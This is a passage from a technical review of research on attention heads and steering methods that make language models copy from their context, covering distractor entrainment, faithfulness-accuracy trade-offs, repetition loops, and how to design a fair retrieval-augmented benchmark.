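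Turning the heads off did little damage to spelling correction or simple arithmetic. Accuracy at correcting spelling, with two worked examples in the prompt, fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, and accuracy at arithmetic, tested without examples, stayed at 100%. But neither task requires the model to answer from a document, and Niu and colleagues didn't test whether the model could still find an answer that the context contained. A head that promotes "Haddad" because it is in the prompt may also promote "Okafor" when the prompt contains the right press release, in which case turning it off would make the model less faithful.

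### Are the heads specific to one kind of fact?

The same search on 14 other relations, such as a country's currency or a company's headquarters, found 30 to 110 heads for each. The lists differed, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. If so, a RAG system that handles many kinds of fact would need many separate lists.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this by trying each list on other relations. They used the same model and 19 relations in four families, such as part–whole and taxonomy. Their distracting statements were always true, for example "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before a question about China. With $M$ for the correct answer's lead over the distracting one, they measured

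$$R = \frac{M_{\text{heads off}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{no context}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

A value of 1 means that turning off the heads restored the entire lead that the distracting statement had removed. The measure includes only prompts where the statement reduced the lead by at least 0.5, about three-quarters of all prompts.

| 80 heads turned off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
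| Found by searching all relations together | 1.46 |
| Found by searching the tested relation | 1.40 |
| Found by searching the tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| Found by searching the family, without the heads in the first row | 0.96 |
| Heads that single-relation searches rarely found | 0.08 |

One shared list therefore worked about as well as a separate list for each relation, though lists still did somewhat better on the relation they came from. Compared with the average list tested on the same relation, a list from that relation recovered 0.51 more, a list from another relation in the same family recovered 0.07 more, and a list from a different family recovered 0.05 less. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a shared core of heads plus others that depend on the relation.

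On average, a single-relation list contained about 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. In total, 75 of the shared heads appeared on at least one single-relation list, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random lists of 80 heads would include about 63 of them.

Turning off the shared heads also did less harm to ordinary factual recall than turning off the heads found by searching a single relation. Zheng and Shi suggest that searching one relation picks up heads that help recall that kind of fact, along with the ones that copy the distractor. They repeated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but used only short template sentences with single-token answers. They acknowledge that they didn't study cases where following the context helps.

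### Steering towards the context

Entrainment shows that models copy some irrelevant text without any intervention. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured what happens when an intervention makes a model rely on its context more. They didn't single out any attention heads. Four of their five methods add a vector to the residual stream at one layer and position:

- DiffMean uses the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted answers.
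- LinearProbe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two apart.
- SSV trains a vector directly to make the wanted answers more likely.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of LinearProbe and SSV.

The fifth, PartialOR, removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one.

They trained the interventions on 256 examples from NQ-Swap, the set of questions with altered passages, to favor the answer in the altered passage over the original answer. They also included questions without passages, paired with the original answers, so that the models would still use their own knowledge when they had no context. For the test, they wrote distractor passages that were on the same topic as the question but didn't answer it. For example, they paired a question about the 1994 college basketball champions with a sentence about the 1996 champions.

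The table shows the unsteered models' accuracy in percent and how many percentage points each method changes it. The correct answer is the one in the passage for the "altered" rows and the original answer for the other rows.

| Model and context | Unsteered | DiffMean | LinearProbe | SSV | ReFT-r1 | PartialOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 35 | +17 | +17 | +22 | +22 | +20 |
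| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 49 | −1 | −1 | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distractor | 46 | −21 | −25 | −25 | −25 | −22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, altered | 55 | +25 | +27 | +21 | +26 | +25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 42 | −2 | −3 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, distractor | 25 | −21 | −21 | −17 | −24 | −20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, altered | 52 | +10 | +11 | +8 | +13 | +15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 32 | −5 | 0 | −7 | −3 | −3 |
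| Llama-3.2-3B, distractor | 22 | −18 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −17 |
| Gemma-2-2B, altered | 55 | +14 | +14 | +10 | +8 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 18 | +2 | −4 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, distractor | 14 | −13 | −12 | −11 | −10 | −10 |

Every method made every model follow the altered passages more often but answer less accurately when the passage was a distractor. With ReFT-r1, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on distractors fell from 25% to 1%. Accuracy without any context changed much less, so a developer who tested only with altered passages and with no context would have seen a clear improvement in most cases.

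Suppose a system receives only altered passages and distractors, and it should follow the altered ones. By these figures, steering stops helping overall once the share of distractors reaches a threshold between 36% and 56%, depending on the model and method. A search tool that often returns the wrong document could reach that threshold.

The training data probably explain much of this result. Every passage in the training examples contained the wanted answer, so a vector that made the model repeat the passage would do as well as one that made it use the passage only when it answered the question. Adding distractors to the training examples might reduce the damage, but Goyal and Daumé didn't try this. Their score also records only whether the original answer disappeared, not whether the model gave the distractor's answer instead. They didn't measure any heads, so the idea that strengthening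 copying heads would do the same damage is still an inference.

Greater faithfulness can also make answers less accurate, because the altered passages are often false. In the paper's example, the altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils as the 1994 champions, but the Arkansas Razorbacks won the title. A model that gives the "updated" answer follows the passage but gets the champion wrong.

### When a model copies itself

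Copying heads can also copy from text the model has just written. If an answer already contains the same sentence twice and that sentence starts again, an induction head can copy from either earlier occurrence, and each new repetition adds another.

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) turned off induction heads at the point where repetition began in 100 generated texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, turning off the top 3% of heads (31 heads) sharply reduced the repetition. Turning off more heads brought some of it back, and turning off random heads also reduced it somewhat. Induction heads therefore contribute to the repetition, but other heads do too.

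Turning off these 31 heads also made the model much worse at recognising patterns. The researchers showed it ten labelled sequences and asked it to label another, for example by whether it repeats a pair of letters, as "XHXH" does. Without the heads, the share of patterned sequences that the model recognised fell by 75 to 77 percentage points on three tasks with letters and by 53 to 63 points on two with words. The model became better at rejecting sequences without the pattern, so its overall accuracy fell less, by roughly 19 to 31 points.

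A less disruptive option was to turn off 250 feed-forward neurons in the middle layers, chosen because they become more active when a model repeats itself. This also reduced repetition, and recognition of the patterns fell by at most 7 points.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, a preprint since withdrawn, put more of the blame on induction heads. They asked models to repeat a word a set number of times, up to 512, and found that the models often carried on far beyond the target. With $I_h$ for the effect of patching head $h$, they measured the induction heads' share of all heads' influence:

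$$\tau = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h|}{\sum_{h} |I_h|}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose sharply during repetition and stayed fairly low on ordinary test questions. They then scaled the induction heads down instead of turning them off, dividing their output by $\log(t+2)$ at the $t$-th generated token. This leaves about a sixth of the normal output by token 512. According to the text, the model then followed the requested counts up to 512, but a table lists a count of 118.9 for the target of 512. Given this contradiction and the withdrawal, the experiment adds little to the results of Doan and colleagues.

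Evidence also suggests that loops don't all have the same cause. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token, which led to repetition 82% of the time. They compared these natural loops with loops they induced by putting the same phrase in the prompt twice. In Pythia-1.4B, two heads promoted both kinds of loop, and others promoted only one kind. Most heads contributed a little to the natural loops but almost nothing to the induced ones, where a few heads counteracted the repetition, as a copy-suppression head would. The experiment measured the heads' outputs and didn't test what happens when heads are removed, but it suggests that induction is only part of the cause.

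A faithfulness score may not reflect repetition. If a summary repeats one correct sentence from a press release ten times, the press release still supports every claim in the summary.

### What a fair test needs

If the press release naming Okafor is a forgery, any method that makes a model more faithful to its context also makes it wrong more often. The forged release could match a genuine one word for word. The model would then receive the same prompt and give the same answer in both cases, so no change to its heads could improve one case without harming the other.

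The value of the change then depends on how reliable the documents are. Suppose a method raises the share of answers that follow the release from 60% to 90%, and the model otherwise answers "Lindgren". If 10% of releases are false, accuracy rises from 58% to 82%. If 60% of releases are false, it falls from 48% to 42%. A method such as JuICE can push a model towards either source, so the user has to choose which one to favour.

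With an irrelevant document, however, the prompt contains the information the model needs to avoid the error. The release about Haddad names the Castle Museum, so a model that connects each name with the right museum can ignore the release.

A benchmark with only correct, relevant documents can't distinguish such a model from one that repeats whatever name it finds. Given the genuine release, both answer "Okafor" and get full marks. Altered passages, as in NQ-Swap, don't solve this because the expected answer is still always in the passage. A fair test would ask comparable questions under the four conditions in the table. Okafor is the director in the first row, and Lindgren is the director in the others.

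| Context | Example | Accurate answer | Likely error from too much copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and true | Genuine release naming Okafor | Okafor | None |
| Irrelevant | Release about Haddad and the Castle Museum | Lindgren | Haddad |
| Relevant but false | Forged release naming Okafor | Lindgren | Okafor |
| Absent | No release | Lindgren | None |

If the model is instructed to use only the document, it should decline to answer when the document is irrelevant. The irrelevant document should resemble the relevant one and contain a plausible wrong answer, since unrelated text would make the test too easy. Prompts that mix relevant and irrelevant documents would also help, as when CoDA's developers added unrelated passages.

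Researchers should keep the four scores separate, because in an average, a gain on relevant documents could offset a large loss on irrelevant ones. Goyal and Daumé prepared inputs of all four kinds but did not report results for passages that support the original answer. Researchers should also use all four conditions to choose the strength of an intervention, since tuning it on relevant documents alone will tend to lead to too much copying.
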